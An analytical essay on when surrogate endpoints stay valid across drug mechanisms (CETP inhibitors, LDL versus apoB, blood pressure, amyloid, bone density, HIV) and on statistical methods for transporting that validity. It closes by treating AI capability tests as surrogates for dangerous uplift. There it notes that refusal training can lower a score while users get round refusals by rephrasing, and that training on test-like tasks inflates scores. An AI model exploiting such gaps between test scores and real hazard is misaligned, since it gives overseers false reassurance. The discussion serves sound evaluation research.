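The evidence now suggests that raising HDL cholesterol doesn't prevent heart attacks, even though people with more HDL have fewer of them, including among those taking statins. Researchers had a plausible reason to think it would help, because HDL particles can carry cholesterol away from the arteries.

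Some of that evidence is genetic. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes a Danish study of people with a faulty copy of ABCA1, a gene involved in making HDL. Their HDL cholesterol was 17 mg/dL lower than other people's. In one of the study's cohorts, a difference of that size was associated with a 70% higher risk of heart disease, but the people with the faulty gene had no more heart disease than anyone else (odds ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.53 to 1.62). *Association of CETP Gene Variants With Risk for Vascular and Nonvascular Diseases* reports that, in 151,217 Chinese adults, variants that raised HDL cholesterol without lowering LDL had no detectable association with cardiovascular disease.

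Niacin raises HDL, but adding it to a statin brought no clear benefit in the AIM-HIGH trial, according to Healio's *Nonstatins*. HPS2-THRIVE, a much larger niacin trial, also found no significant reduction in vascular events, and it found an increase in serious side effects.

HDL's slope seems to be close to zero for every kind of drug, so HDL isn't an example of mechanism-specific validity. Confounding probably explains most of its association with outcomes in patient records. LDL is more interesting because it has worked so well as a surrogate for some drugs.

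### Four CETP inhibitors

CETP is a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL and related particles. Blocking it raises HDL cholesterol, and the stronger inhibitors also lower LDL cholesterol. Companies took four of these drugs into large outcome trials, mostly in patients already taking a statin:

| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Main cardiovascular outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
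| Torcetrapib | +72% | −25% | 25% higher rate |
| Dalcetrapib | +30% | no effect | no reduction |
| Evacetrapib | +133% | −31% | no difference |
| Anacetrapib | raised | lowered | significantly lower rate |

The clearest reversal is torcetrapib, which improved both kinds of cholesterol in a trial of 15,067 patients but raised the death rate by 58%. Fleming and Powers blame a strategy they call "bridging", in which evidence that a surrogate works for one drug class, here statins, is used to justify relying on it for another. They suggest that torcetrapib did harm by acting on the hormones that control blood pressure. It raised systolic pressure by an average of 5.4 mmHg and increased levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt.

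The explanation is plausible but incomplete. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. That comparison isn't randomised, so it doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause. But patients whose potassium fell more than average had a higher risk of death, which fits an effect of aldosterone. The investigators couldn't exclude harm from blocking CETP itself.

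*Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) tested evacetrapib in 12,092 patients after earlier studies had shown no sign of torcetrapib's side effects. Evacetrapib didn't increase deaths, so the deaths on torcetrapib were probably due to that particular molecule. But it didn't reduce cardiovascular events either, which occurred in 12.9% of treated patients and 12.8% of those on placebo. This was puzzling, because evacetrapib lacked torcetrapib's side effects and lowered LDL by enough that it should have prevented many heart attacks.

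### Cholesterol or particles?

In 2017, Ference, Kastelein and colleagues offered an explanation in *Association of Genetic Variants Related to CETP Inhibitors and Statins*. They used Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited gene variants as a natural trial. Parents pass on their variants more or less at random, so people with a variant that weakens CETP resemble a group assigned to a small dose of a CETP inhibitor for life. Other variants mimic statins, ezetimibe or PCSK9 inhibitors.

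Among 102,837 people, the variants behaved almost identically. For each 10 mg/dL by which they lowered LDL cholesterol, the odds of a major cardiovascular event were:

- 0.84 times as high for CETP variants
- 0.83 times as high for statin-like variants
- 0.82 times as high for PCSK9 variants
- 0.84 times as high for ezetimibe-like variants

So nothing seems wrong with CETP as a target. The difference appeared when Ference and colleagues looked at people who had both the CETP and statin-like variants. LDL cholesterol measures how much cholesterol LDL particles carry. Researchers estimate the number of particles separately, by measuring apolipoprotein B (apoB), a protein found on each LDL particle and on related ones.

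| | Change in LDL cholesterol | Change in apoB | Odds ratio for events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CETP variants, fewer statin-like variants | −2.2 mg/dL | −2.1 mg/dL | 0.946 |
| CETP variants, more statin-like variants | −2.1 mg/dL | −0.6 mg/dL | 0.985 |

LDL cholesterol fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, but the number of particles and the risk both fell much less in the second. If arteries are damaged by the number of particles that enter them, a drug that leaves each particle carrying less cholesterol will improve the surrogate more than it helps the patient. LDL cholesterol would then be a proxy, like PSA in prostate cancer. Statins lower LDL cholesterol by removing particles, whereas a CETP inhibitor added to a statin lowers it partly by changing what the particles contain.

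This explains the evacetrapib result fairly well. In the drug's trial, LDL cholesterol fell by 29 mg/dL, which Ference and colleagues calculate should have prevented 13% to 19% of major cardiovascular events. But apoB fell by only 12 mg/dL, which should have prevented 5% to 8%. For cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, the trial found a hazard ratio of 0.97, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.10. A benefit of 5% to 8% is well within that interval and most of the 13% to 19% range is outside it, but the trial is equally compatible with no benefit.

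The genetic evidence for the difference between the two groups is weaker than it appears in the table. Only 18,312 people had apoB measurements, and the statistical test for a difference in the CETP variants' effect on risk gave a P value of 0.04. But two other findings support the explanation. Published drug trials show the same mismatch when patients add a CETP inhibitor to a statin. A separate set of 21 variants, which lower LDL cholesterol more than they lower apoB, reduced heart disease in line with their effect on apoB.

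Anacetrapib also fits this pattern. Ference and colleagues note that the REVEAL trial followed about 30,000 patients for a median of four years and found significantly fewer cardiovascular events with the drug. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* attributes this reduction to lower LDL and related cholesterol, not to higher HDL. The longer follow-up gave a modest benefit more time to appear.

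A fifth drug, obicetrapib, will provide another test. The European Commission approved it in September 2026 to lower cholesterol but required the company to submit final results from its outcome trial, PREVAIL, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). Patient.info lists 9,541 patients in PREVAIL and an estimated completion date of 1 November 2026. No results appear to have been published by early December.

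*Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) provides early data from a pooled analysis of 2,884 patients. Over a year, fewer patients had cardiovascular events on obicetrapib than on placebo, but only 123 patients in total had one, according to ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's lipid-lowering effect improves cardiovascular event risk*. Obicetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by 30 mg/dL more than placebo did, and apoB by 16 mg/dL more. Scaling up Ference and colleagues' figures for evacetrapib suggests that this fall in apoB should prevent roughly 7% to 11% of events over two years, and perhaps more over a longer trial.

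Genetic evidence doesn't guarantee that a drug will work, though. Genetic studies also suggest that lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, causes heart disease. But in November 2026 researchers reported that pelacarsen, which lowers lipoprotein(a), had not significantly reduced cardiovascular events in a trial of 8,323 patients. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), the cardiologist Kausik Ray still considers the particle a cause of disease, and suggests that treatment may have come too late or may need to last longer. A gene acts from birth, while a trial typically gives a drug for a few years to people who are already ill.

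Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowers LDL and raises HDL, but in the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial in postmenopausal women, it increased strokes and blood clots and didn't protect the heart. Oestrogen taken by mouth directly promotes clotting, and cholesterol measurements can't detect that effect.

### Blood pressure, glucose, amyloid and bone density

Blood pressure is one of the best-tested surrogates in medicine. Fleming and Powers describe the evidence that an FDA committee reviewed in 2005, from trials with about 500,000 patients. The analysis examined five drug classes separately because their side effects might differ. Across trials, larger falls in blood pressure went with fewer cardiovascular events. These falls predicted the effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly.

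In the ALLHAT trial, patients on doxazosin, which relaxes blood vessels, had more heart failure than patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, although the difference in blood pressure was small. Diuretics remove excess fluid, which probably prevents or masks heart failure regardless of blood pressure. The trial can't show how much of the difference in heart failure was harm from doxazosin and how much was an extra benefit of the diuretic.

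In diabetes the usual surrogate is HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over the past few months. Fleming and Powers accept it as a guide to damage in small blood vessels, such as those of the eyes and kidneys, but it has been much less reliable for heart disease. Another part of the ACCORD trial tested a strategy that lowered HbA1c by an extra percentage point, and more patients died.

Rosiglitazone lowers HbA1c too, but in 2007 Nissen and Wolski combined its trials and found more heart attacks among patients taking it. The evidence for this harm is less clear than Fleming and Powers suggest, because many of the trials were short and recorded few heart attacks. RECORD, a trial designed to test the drug's cardiovascular safety, found more heart failure but no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and removed most of the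 restrictions in 2013 after experts re-examined RECORD.

SGLT2 inhibitors such as Jardiance lower glucose by making the kidneys excrete it. They also reduce hospital admissions for heart failure within months, even in people without diabetes, so lower glucose can't be the main reason. The FDA was right to expect Jardiance to help patients, but it couldn't tell from HbA1c how the drug would do so. Anyone who attributed the benefit to lower glucose would expect far too much from the next glucose-lowering drug.

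In Alzheimer's disease, the surrogate is amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the brain. The antibodies lecanemab and donanemab clear the plaques, and both modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. BACE inhibitors block an enzyme that helps make amyloid. They lowered amyloid, but patients did no better than on placebo, and several of the drugs made memory and thinking slightly worse. The enzyme also processes other proteins that nerve cells need, so blocking it probably harms patients independently of its effect on amyloid.

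However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the antibodies removed far more plaque than the BACE inhibitors did. Fleming and Powers warn that a surrogate that is valid for one drug may not be valid for another whose effect on it differs in size or duration. Even without the side effect, a BACE inhibitor might have done little for patients who already had extensive plaques.

Bone density, like LDL cholesterol, is a reliable surrogate for some drugs but not others. Bisphosphonates slow the breakdown of bone, which raises its density and prevents fractures. Fluoride also raises density, but Svensson lists it as increasing fractures outside the spine. It stimulates new bone and becomes part of the mineral, which raises density more than the strength that density is meant to indicate.

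In the linear model, an analyst could describe fluoride's effect as a different slope, with each unit of added bone density lowering fracture risk less, or as the usual slope plus a direct harmful effect on bone quality. Both descriptions fit data from a single dose equally well, but they lead to different predictions for other doses and different places to look for a better surrogate.

### Surrogates that have held across mechanisms

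Some surrogates have remained valid across drugs with very different mechanisms. Ray counts five ways of lowering LDL cholesterol that have reduced cardiovascular events, and he cites this record to defend enlicitide, the first PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form. Enlicitide was approved in July 2026, before any outcome trial had finished, after it lowered LDL by 56% and 59% in two trials. Ray expects it to reduce events by about 22% for each 38 mg/dL drop in LDL.

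There is a convincing argument that a given reduction in LDL will prevent about as many heart attacks with enlicitide as with earlier drugs. Enlicitide has the same target as antibodies that have already prevented heart attacks, and it removes LDL particles through the same receptor. Earlier trials provide much less evidence about any effects enlicitide has apart from lowering LDL, because it is a new molecule. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, for example, had nothing to do with cholesterol, and no study of statins could have revealed it.

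HIV viral load has worked as a surrogate across even more types of drug. Different antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from entering cells, copying its genes, inserting them into human DNA or assembling new particles. Combinations that keep viral load very low have consistently protected patients from AIDS, whichever of these steps they block. Fleming and Powers, however, rank large, lasting reductions in viral load as only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and only in some treatment settings.

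Viral load probably works as a surrogate for antiretroviral drugs because the virus drives the disease and all of these drugs stop it from multiplying. For most patients, their side effects are small compared with the benefit of preventing AIDS. The same reasoning doesn't apply to CD4 count. Two large trials in adults with HIV found that interleukin-2 raised the count but didn't reduce serious illness or death. Viral load can also mislead for some outcomes, as it did for zidovudine's effect on mother-to-child transmission.

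### What counts as a class?

Doctors usually group drugs by target, the molecule a drug acts on, but this can be an unreliable guide to how a drug will affect patients. Among the CETP inhibitors, which share a target, one increased deaths, one helped patients and two did neither. Statins, ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors have different targets but behave alike.

Fleming and Powers suggest a more demanding standard. They argue that validity can't be extended from one treatment to another if the two differ in any of these respects:

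- how much, and for how long, they affect the part of the disease that the surrogate captures
- how they affect other parts of the disease
- their unintended effects

Taken literally, this would put nearly every drug in its own class, because no two molecules have exactly the same unintended effects. A more practical approach, based on the linear model, is to define the class separately for each term. For the slope, drugs belong together if they change S by changing the same underlying thing, such as the number of LDL particles or the amount of virus. This class can be broad and include several targets. For the direct effect, the class is much narrower and may be a single molecule, or even a single dose.

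The target still matters for a drug's direct effect when blocking that target causes the harm. This seems true of BACE inhibitors, since several different molecules impaired thinking, but it was probably not true of torcetrapib. In 2007, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUSTRATE Presented at ACC 2007* (2010), nobody knew whether all CETP inhibitors would cause the same harm as torcetrapib. Researchers needed large trials of other CETP inhibitors to find out.

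Researchers also risk drawing the boundaries between classes after seeing the results. If they put every failure in a separate class, a surrogate can never fail within its own. The distinction between particles and cholesterol is less open to this objection, because researchers can measure apoB before they know a trial's outcome, and because it leads to a prediction about obicetrapib that PREVAIL could contradict.

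Dividing drugs into narrower classes also leaves less evidence for each class. The blood-pressure analysis could examine five classes separately because it included about 500,000 patients. With only nine trials of EGFR drugs, Papanikos and colleagues couldn't distinguish a slope of zero from a slope of one.

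## Can validity be carried to a drug whose effect on the outcome is unknown?

Researchers use a surrogate when they haven't measured the outcome, so the evidence that the surrogate works has to come from another study. Statisticians use the word "transport" for taking a relation between S and Y from one setting and applying it in another where nobody has measured Y. Hsiao and colleagues describe the problem with two randomised studies. Study A measured both S and Y. Study B, perhaps of a new drug, measured only S and found that the drug improved it. (A on its own still means the treatment.) The question is whether the drug in Study B could be making Y worse.

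Let f(s, a) again be the average outcome among people with surrogate level s in arm a. The treatment's effect on Y in Study B is then

Σ f_B(s, 1) P_B(S = s | A = 1) − Σ f_B(s, 0) P_B(S = s | A = 0)

Study B gives the distribution of S in each arm but neither of the two f_B curves. The usual solution is to use the curves from Study A instead.

The invented liver and gut drugs show how this can go wrong. Study A tests the liver drug, has no confounding, and meets both Prentice's criterion and the conditions that rule out a reversal. Study B then tests the gut drug, which raises everyone's S by four points. The curves from Study A predict four more good outcomes per hundred people, but there are two fewer because the gut drug strains the heart. A Study A ten times as large would not have corrected the prediction, because nobody in it took the gut drug.

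### When does the relation stay the same?

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, another computer scientist, worked out when transport is justified. The distribution of outcomes at each level of S, in each arm, must be the same in both studies:

P_B(Y | S, A) = P_A(Y | S, A)

If this condition holds, the borrowed curves are correct, and the formula above gives the right effect even if S is distributed quite differently in Study B. A researcher can judge whether it holds by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marking every variable whose causes differ between the studies. The condition holds if those differences provide no further information about Y once S and A are known.

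Suppose the studies differ only in something that affects S. The relation between S and Y then carries over if they have no unmeasured common cause, and fails if they do. In the invented CD4 trial, untreated women with 500 cells would have about 88 uninfected babies per hundred. If every woman in a new study had already taken interleukin-2, a woman with 500 cells would have started with 300 and would have a high viral load, so the figure would be 75. The figures differ because interleukin-2 changed which women have a given count, without changing Y or its causes.

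A direct effect is less of a problem if Study B tests the same drug as Study A, because the curve for treated patients already includes the drug's toxicity. With a new drug, researchers have to assume that its direct effect is the same as the old drug's and that it doesn't change the relationship between S and unmeasured causes of Y. A new mechanism can violate either assumption, and researchers can't detect this in Study B without measuring Y.

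The diagram usefully makes these assumptions explicit, but researchers still need to know which arrows to draw. Someone who left out torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone could have applied the method correctly and still concluded that cholesterol was a valid surrogate for judging the drug.

### How large must the effect on the surrogate be?

With data from many earlier trials, researchers can allow for some variation in the relation and require a margin of safety. In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on S that predicts a benefit on Y with a chosen level of confidence. On a graph of trial results, it is the point where the lower edge of the prediction interval crosses zero.

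Blood pressure makes a convenient example, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose that each 1 mmHg by which a drug lowers blood pressure prevents 0.3 strokes a year per 1,000 patients, on average. The true effects of individual drugs scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.6. If there have been enough trials to know the line and the scatter almost exactly, the lower edge of the 95% prediction interval for a drug that lowers blood pressure by x mmHg is

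0.3x − 1.96 × 0.6

This is zero when x is 3.9, so the threshold is 3.9 mmHg. Half as much scatter would lower it to about 2 mmHg, and having only a few trials would raise it, because the line itself would be uncertain.

Elliott and colleagues (2015), in *Surrogacy marker paradox measures in meta-analytic settings*, turned the question round and estimated the probability of a reversal in a new trial. They assume that effects on S and Y across trials follow a joint normal distribution. In the blood-pressure example, this gives

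probability of harm = Φ(−0.3x ÷ 0.6)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Fall in blood pressure | Strokes prevented per 1,000 patients a year (95% prediction interval) | Probability that the drug increases strokes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mmHg | 0.3 (−0.9 to 1.5) | 31% |
| 2 mmHg | 0.6 (−0.6 to 1.8) | 16% |
| 4 mmHg | 1.2 (0.0 to 2.4) | 2% |
| 6 mmHg | 1.8 (0.6 to 3.0) | 0.1% |

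Both methods assume that the new drug's distance from the line is another random draw from the same scatter. A drug with a new mechanism can easily violate this assumption, however large its effect on the surrogate, because it may have a side effect that the earlier drugs didn't have. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg but also causes two extra strokes per 1,000 patients by another route, the probability of harm is about 63%, not 0.1%.

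These methods offer some protection if the earlier trials covered many mechanisms, because the scatter then includes differences between drug classes. The protection depends on the number of classes rather than the number of trials. Twenty trials of two classes give only two examples of how a mechanism can affect the relation, however precisely they estimate the line.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extended the method to include patients' characteristics, whose effects on S and Y can vary from trial to trial. This helps if the new trial enrols older or sicker patients than the earlier trials did, but not if the new drug has a side effect that no earlier patient could have had.

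The normal distribution is also a strong assumption. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* reports simulations in which the relation between S and Y was curved and S was distributed differently in the new study. In one, the true probability of a reversal was 77%, but Elliott and colleagues' method estimated 37% on average. In another, the true probability was 8% and the average estimate was 38%. The simulations did not fully meet the method's assumptions, so they don't show how well it performs when those assumptions hold.

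### Changing the curves at random

A threshold effect requires a collection of trials, but often there is only one Study A. Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how different the curves in Study B would have to be for the drug to do harm. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the two curves relating S to Y in Study A, one for each arm.
2. Generate a random pair of smooth curves that deviate from them.
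3. Use the new curves to calculate the effect on Y from the values of S measured in Study B.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and count how often the effect is negative.

They call the share of negative results the resilience probability. The name is confusing because this is the probability of a reversal, so a low value is good. In their closing discussion, they treat a low value as a warning, which contradicts their definition. They also report a resilience bound, a value that a chosen share (usually 90%) of the simulated effects exceed.

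In the main version of the method, two settings control the random curves. σ² determines how far they deviate from Study A's curves, and θ determines how slowly the deviation changes with S. If θ is small, a curve can be above Study A's curve at one level of S and below it at the next, so the deviations partly cancel. If θ is large, a curve may stay on the same side of Study A's curve at almost every level of S.

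Hsiao and colleagues tried the method on two HIV trials that each compared a three-drug treatment with a two-drug treatment. The surrogate S was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the outcome Y was the change in viral load. Study A had both measurements for 830 patients, while Study B had only CD4 counts, for 352 patients. With σ² = 1.25 and θ = 2, the resilience probability was 0.014 and the bound was 0.41, so the risk of a reversal looked low. It still looked low with θ = 1, but when σ² and θ were both 5, the bound was negative.

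The researchers chose these settings by hand, and the result depends heavily on them. The reported standard error of 0.0144 accounts for sampling error in Study B but not the choice of settings. One study can't show how much the curves vary between studies, so there is no obvious way to estimate σ² and θ from it.

The method also does not account for how the new drug works. The third drug was indinavir in Study A and nevirapine in Study B. They block different steps in the virus's life cycle, but both suppress the virus, so there was little reason to expect harm. If Study B had instead tested interleukin-2 and produced exactly the same CD4 counts, the calculation would still have given 0.014, even though interleukin-2 raises the count without suppressing the virus.

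The random curves are also centred on Study A's curves, so the simulation treats unexpected benefit and unexpected harm as equally likely. This is reasonable for ordinary differences between studies, but not if pharmacologists suspect that a new drug is toxic. An analyst could lower the treated curve to reflect that suspicion, but would need an estimate of the toxicity, which Study B did not provide.

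### Learning the variation from many studies

*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework* removes the need to choose the settings by hand. Hsiao and Parast fit an average curve for each arm to earlier studies and estimate from the same data how much individual studies differ from it. They then generate random curves with that amount of variation and apply them to the new study's values of S. In the two simulations described above, the true probabilities of a reversal were 77% and 8%, and this method's average estimates were 76% and 8%.

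They applied it to trials comparing two schizophrenia drugs, risperidone and haloperidol. The surrogate was improvement on an 18-item symptom scale, and the outcome was improvement on a longer, 30-item scale. They treated each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study, keeping the 28 psychiatrists who had at least six patients on each drug. They then held back two of these studies and tried to predict them from the other 26. Risperidone looked better on the short scale in both held-back studies, but on the long scale it looked better in only one and worse in the other.

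The estimated probability of a reversal was 0.15 for the psychiatrist whose results showed one and 0.02 for the other. Hsiao and Parast conclude that the method can tell the two situations apart. But the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, far larger than the difference between the estimates. Hsiao and Parast had also picked the two psychiatrists because of their results, and with so few patients per psychiatrist, the apparent reversal could have been due to chance. The application shows that the method can be run on real data, but it is very weak evidence that the method can detect reversals.

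It also doesn't test a new mechanism, because every psychiatrist compared the same two drugs. Researchers have to assume that a new drug's curves come from the same population as the earlier ones. Hsiao and Parast note that their method treats the values of S as fixed and lets only the curves vary, which may be wrong if an underlying mechanism changes both. A drug with a new mechanism could well do this by raising S a great deal in a way that reduces the benefit of each point, as fluoride does with bone density.

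### Preparing for the worst case

Liu and colleagues propose a "distributionally robust" method based on the worst case rather than an average one. Unlike the methods above, it addresses uncertainty about whether the people whose surrogate improves are the ones who benefit. A trial can't show this because it never reveals both of a person's potential outcomes.

Write ΔS and ΔY for the treatment's effects on one person's surrogate and outcome. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies ΔS by a weight β to predict ΔY. The prediction is useful to the extent that it reduces the average squared error, compared with ignoring the surrogate:

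E(ΔY²) − E[(ΔY − βΔS)²] = 2βE(ΔS × ΔY) − β²E(ΔS²)

The averages on the right depend on the link between the two potential results, which nobody observes. For each β, the method finds the least favourable link among a wide range that fit the trial data, then picks the β with the best worst-case score. Ignoring the surrogate (β = 0) always scores zero, so the final score can't be negative. When the data can't rule out that improvements in S tend to go with harm, β shrinks towards zero and the method stops making predictions.

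To carry the result to a new population, Liu and colleagues assume that people with the same measured traits would have the same distribution of S and Y under each treatment in both populations, so only the mix of patients can differ. A new mechanism would break that assumption, so the worst case here does not include an unexpectedly toxic drug. Liu and colleagues also point out that the protection concerns individual effects and does not by itself rule out the usual paradox about averages.

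Their example nevertheless applies a relation found with some treatments to a different one. The target trial tested a very-low-protein diet with supplements in 255 people with advanced kidney disease. S was the change in kidney filtration after 18 months and Y was the change after two years. Because the trial had measured Y, the researchers could compare each forecast with the trial's own estimate of the effect on Y, a benefit of 1.66 (standard error 0.72).

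| Source of the relation | Patients | Worst-case score (maximum 1) | Forecast (standard error) | Forecast by an earlier method (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-protein diet | 584 | 0.28 | 2.34 (2.75) | 2.33 (9.20) |
| Dapagliflozin | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.25 (0.72) | 1.46 (1.48) |
| Aliskiren | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.00 (2.17) | 3.88 (8.42) |

The earlier method assumes that a person's results with and without treatment are unrelated. Surprisingly, the forecasts closest to the actual result came from a drug trial, not from the other diet trial. Most of the standard errors are too large to show which source is better, so this doesn't establish that the relation holds when the mechanism changes. The test is also easy, since S and Y are the same measurement taken six months apart. The aliskiren result shows a drawback of caution, because the method predicted no benefit from a diet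 that seems to have had one.

### What regulators and doctors do

Regulators rely mostly on judgement rather than these calculations. International guidelines on clinical trials, quoted in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation*, base the strength of a surrogate on three kinds of evidence: biological plausibility, its ability to predict outcomes in epidemiological studies, and trials in which effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the outcome. The quoted passage doesn't specify whether those trials must have tested similar drugs.

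The US regulator, the FDA, links surrogates to mechanisms more explicitly. Its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* has a column for the drug's mechanism of action. The FDA decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, depending partly on the disease, the patients, the mechanism and the available treatments. It warns companies not to assume that a surrogate accepted for one development programme will suit another in a different clinical setting. If a drug receives accelerated approval based on a surrogate and later trials fail to confirm the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for that use and leaves it out of the table.

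Some entries have the label "mechanism agnostic" instead of a particular mechanism. The FDA uses this label when a surrogate is associated with many mechanisms rather than tied to one causal pathway. In the version online in April 2024, 33 entries had the label, 25 for adults and eight for children. Twenty of the 33 concerned cancer, and the others included blood pressure in hypertension and filtration rate in chronic kidney disease.

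The label seems to describe how widely developers can use a surrogate. It doesn't show that the surrogate predicts outcomes regardless of the drug's mechanism. Pathological complete response in breast cancer had the label in 2024, although its trial-level R² was only 0.03 in the pooled analysis of 12 trials that Buyse and colleagues discuss. Progression-free survival in multiple myeloma also had the label, despite the deaths in the venetoclax trial.

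The mechanism column is also less informative than its name suggests. The entry for LDL cholesterol is "lipid-lowering", which describes the drug's effect on the surrogate and would cover both statins and CETP inhibitors. The entry for amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease is "monoclonal antibody". That describes a type of molecule, but it at least excludes BACE inhibitors, which lowered amyloid without helping patients.

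A few entries are much stricter, and they seem to me the best model for handling the problem. Bone density is acceptable for osteoporosis in men, or osteoporosis caused by steroid drugs, only after trials in postmenopausal women have shown that the treatment prevents new spinal fractures. The surrogate then extends the result to new patients but not to a new drug, so fluoride would not have qualified. Similarly, under the entry for H5N1 flu vaccines, developers can infer effectiveness from antibody levels that have predicted protection elsewhere, for example in a trial of a seasonal vaccine made with the same technology.

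In a 1999 article on surrogates for *JAMA*'s Users' Guides to the Medical Literature, Heiner Bucher, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues advised doctors to ask whether trials had shown that improving the surrogate improves the outcome, both for drugs in the same class and for drugs in other classes. Evidence from the same class is most relevant to the drug in question, while evidence from other classes helps to show whether the benefit comes through the surrogate or from something else the drugs in that class share.

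Doctors often can't find this evidence. Joshua Wallach and colleagues (2024) took surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer from the FDA's table and searched for published meta-analyses relating treatment effects on the surrogate to treatment effects on the outcome. They found no suitable ones for more than half of the surrogates. Those they found often didn't show a strong association.

A surrogate without a meta-analysis isn't necessarily bad. Some of these diseases are so rare that there may never be enough trials, and a surrogate can have strong biological support, as when a drug replaces a missing enzyme. But without a collection of trials, nobody can calculate a threshold effect or estimate how much the relation varies. For many accepted surrogates, we therefore have to ask whether trials have established validity for any mechanism before asking whether it extends to a new one.

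### Does a surrogate have to be robust?

Pearl and VanderWeele disagreed about how much to demand of a surrogate. In his comment on VanderWeele's 2013 paper, Pearl argued that the definition of a surrogate should require robustness to change. A surrogate is unnecessary in a study that has measured Y. People want surrogates to make predictions under new conditions, including new treatments that change S in new ways. A definition limited to one treatment in one study therefore leaves out the main reason for having a surrogate.

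VanderWeele replied that a surrogate's usefulness depends on time and context, and the history of LDL cholesterol supports him. If Ference and colleagues are right that the number of particles is what matters, LDL cholesterol might have been a fairly good guide to the cholesterol-related benefit of a CETP inhibitor taken alone. It became a poor one when companies tested the drugs mostly in people already taking statins.

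Requiring a surrogate to be robust to every change seems too strict, because doctors would have had to reject LDL cholesterol, which correctly predicted that ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors would prevent heart attacks. But Pearl's argument still applies to each new use. A company that relies on LDL cholesterol for a new drug is assuming that the surrogate is robust to at least that change, and it should be able to explain why.

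## What corresponds to a drug class when the surrogate is an AI capability test?

An AI capability test is a surrogate in the same sense as a cholesterol test. The surrogate, S, is the system's score, and the outcome, Y, is what the system enables in the world (for dangerous skills, usually the uplift it gives people). The treatment, A, is whatever changed the score. A drug class therefore corresponds to a way of changing the score, such as training the system on more text or teaching it to refuse certain requests.

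*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) sets up the problem in almost the same way. It considers companies that want to release changes to an AI product based on test scores, without running an experiment on users first. Each change, such as a new prompt or a different model, corresponds to a clinical trial and has one effect on the score and another on what users do. An "intervention class" is a set of changes with the same relation between these two effects, so a test can be valid for one class and useless for another.

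The usual checks on AI tests don't establish this. They measure whether an automatic marker agrees with human markers, or whether people prefer the models with higher scores. Comparing models is closer to an individual-level association, because it shows which models do well and not what happens when a developer changes one. Schultzberg adds that Prentice's criterion doesn't fit AI tests naturally, because it needs S and Y from the same patient. A test scores a system's answers, while the outcome depends on what people do, so no single unit has both. The trial-level association avoids this problem, because each change to a system has an effect on both the test score and the outcome.

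### Ways of changing a score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further for particular purposes, and they may give it tools. Any of these steps can move a test score:

| Change | Why the score moves | What may happen to uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More pretraining | The model gains knowledge and skill in many subjects | Probably rises with the score |
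| New data on one subject | The model knows more about that subject | Rises if people lacked that knowledge |
| Training on test-like tasks | The model learns the format and the usual kinds of question | May rise less than the score suggests |
| Reasoning training | The model works through problems at length before answering | May rise most for planning and finding faults |
| Tools, such as web search | The system can look things up | May rise in ways the test doesn't cover |
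| Refusal training | The model declines to answer test questions | May hardly fall if users can rephrase their requests |

The last column is conjecture based on how each change works. As with drugs, two changes should have similar slopes if they move the score by changing the same underlying ability, though their direct effects may still differ. Most releases combine several changes, like a pill that contains several drugs, so a new model may not belong to any single class.

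Of the ways to raise a test score without more pretraining, training on test-like tasks has the best evidence. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models. With the same pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on a set of maths problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests, so the newer models had apparently scored higher because they had already had more of this training. But the researchers didn't measure any outcome outside the tests, so the training may also have made the models somewhat more useful.

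### False reassurance

In medicine, the costly error is to approve a drug that improves the surrogate and harms patients. When a test measures a dangerous skill, developers hope for a low score, and the costly error is to trust a score that fell while the hazard rose. The paradox then takes this form:

1. A change to the system lowers its score.
2. Higher scores go with more harm.
3. The change increases harm.

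If we negate both S and Y, higher values of each are better again, and every earlier result applies. The opposite error, where the score rises and the hazard falls, leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release. That can be expensive, but it is usually much less serious than releasing a dangerous system without safeguards.

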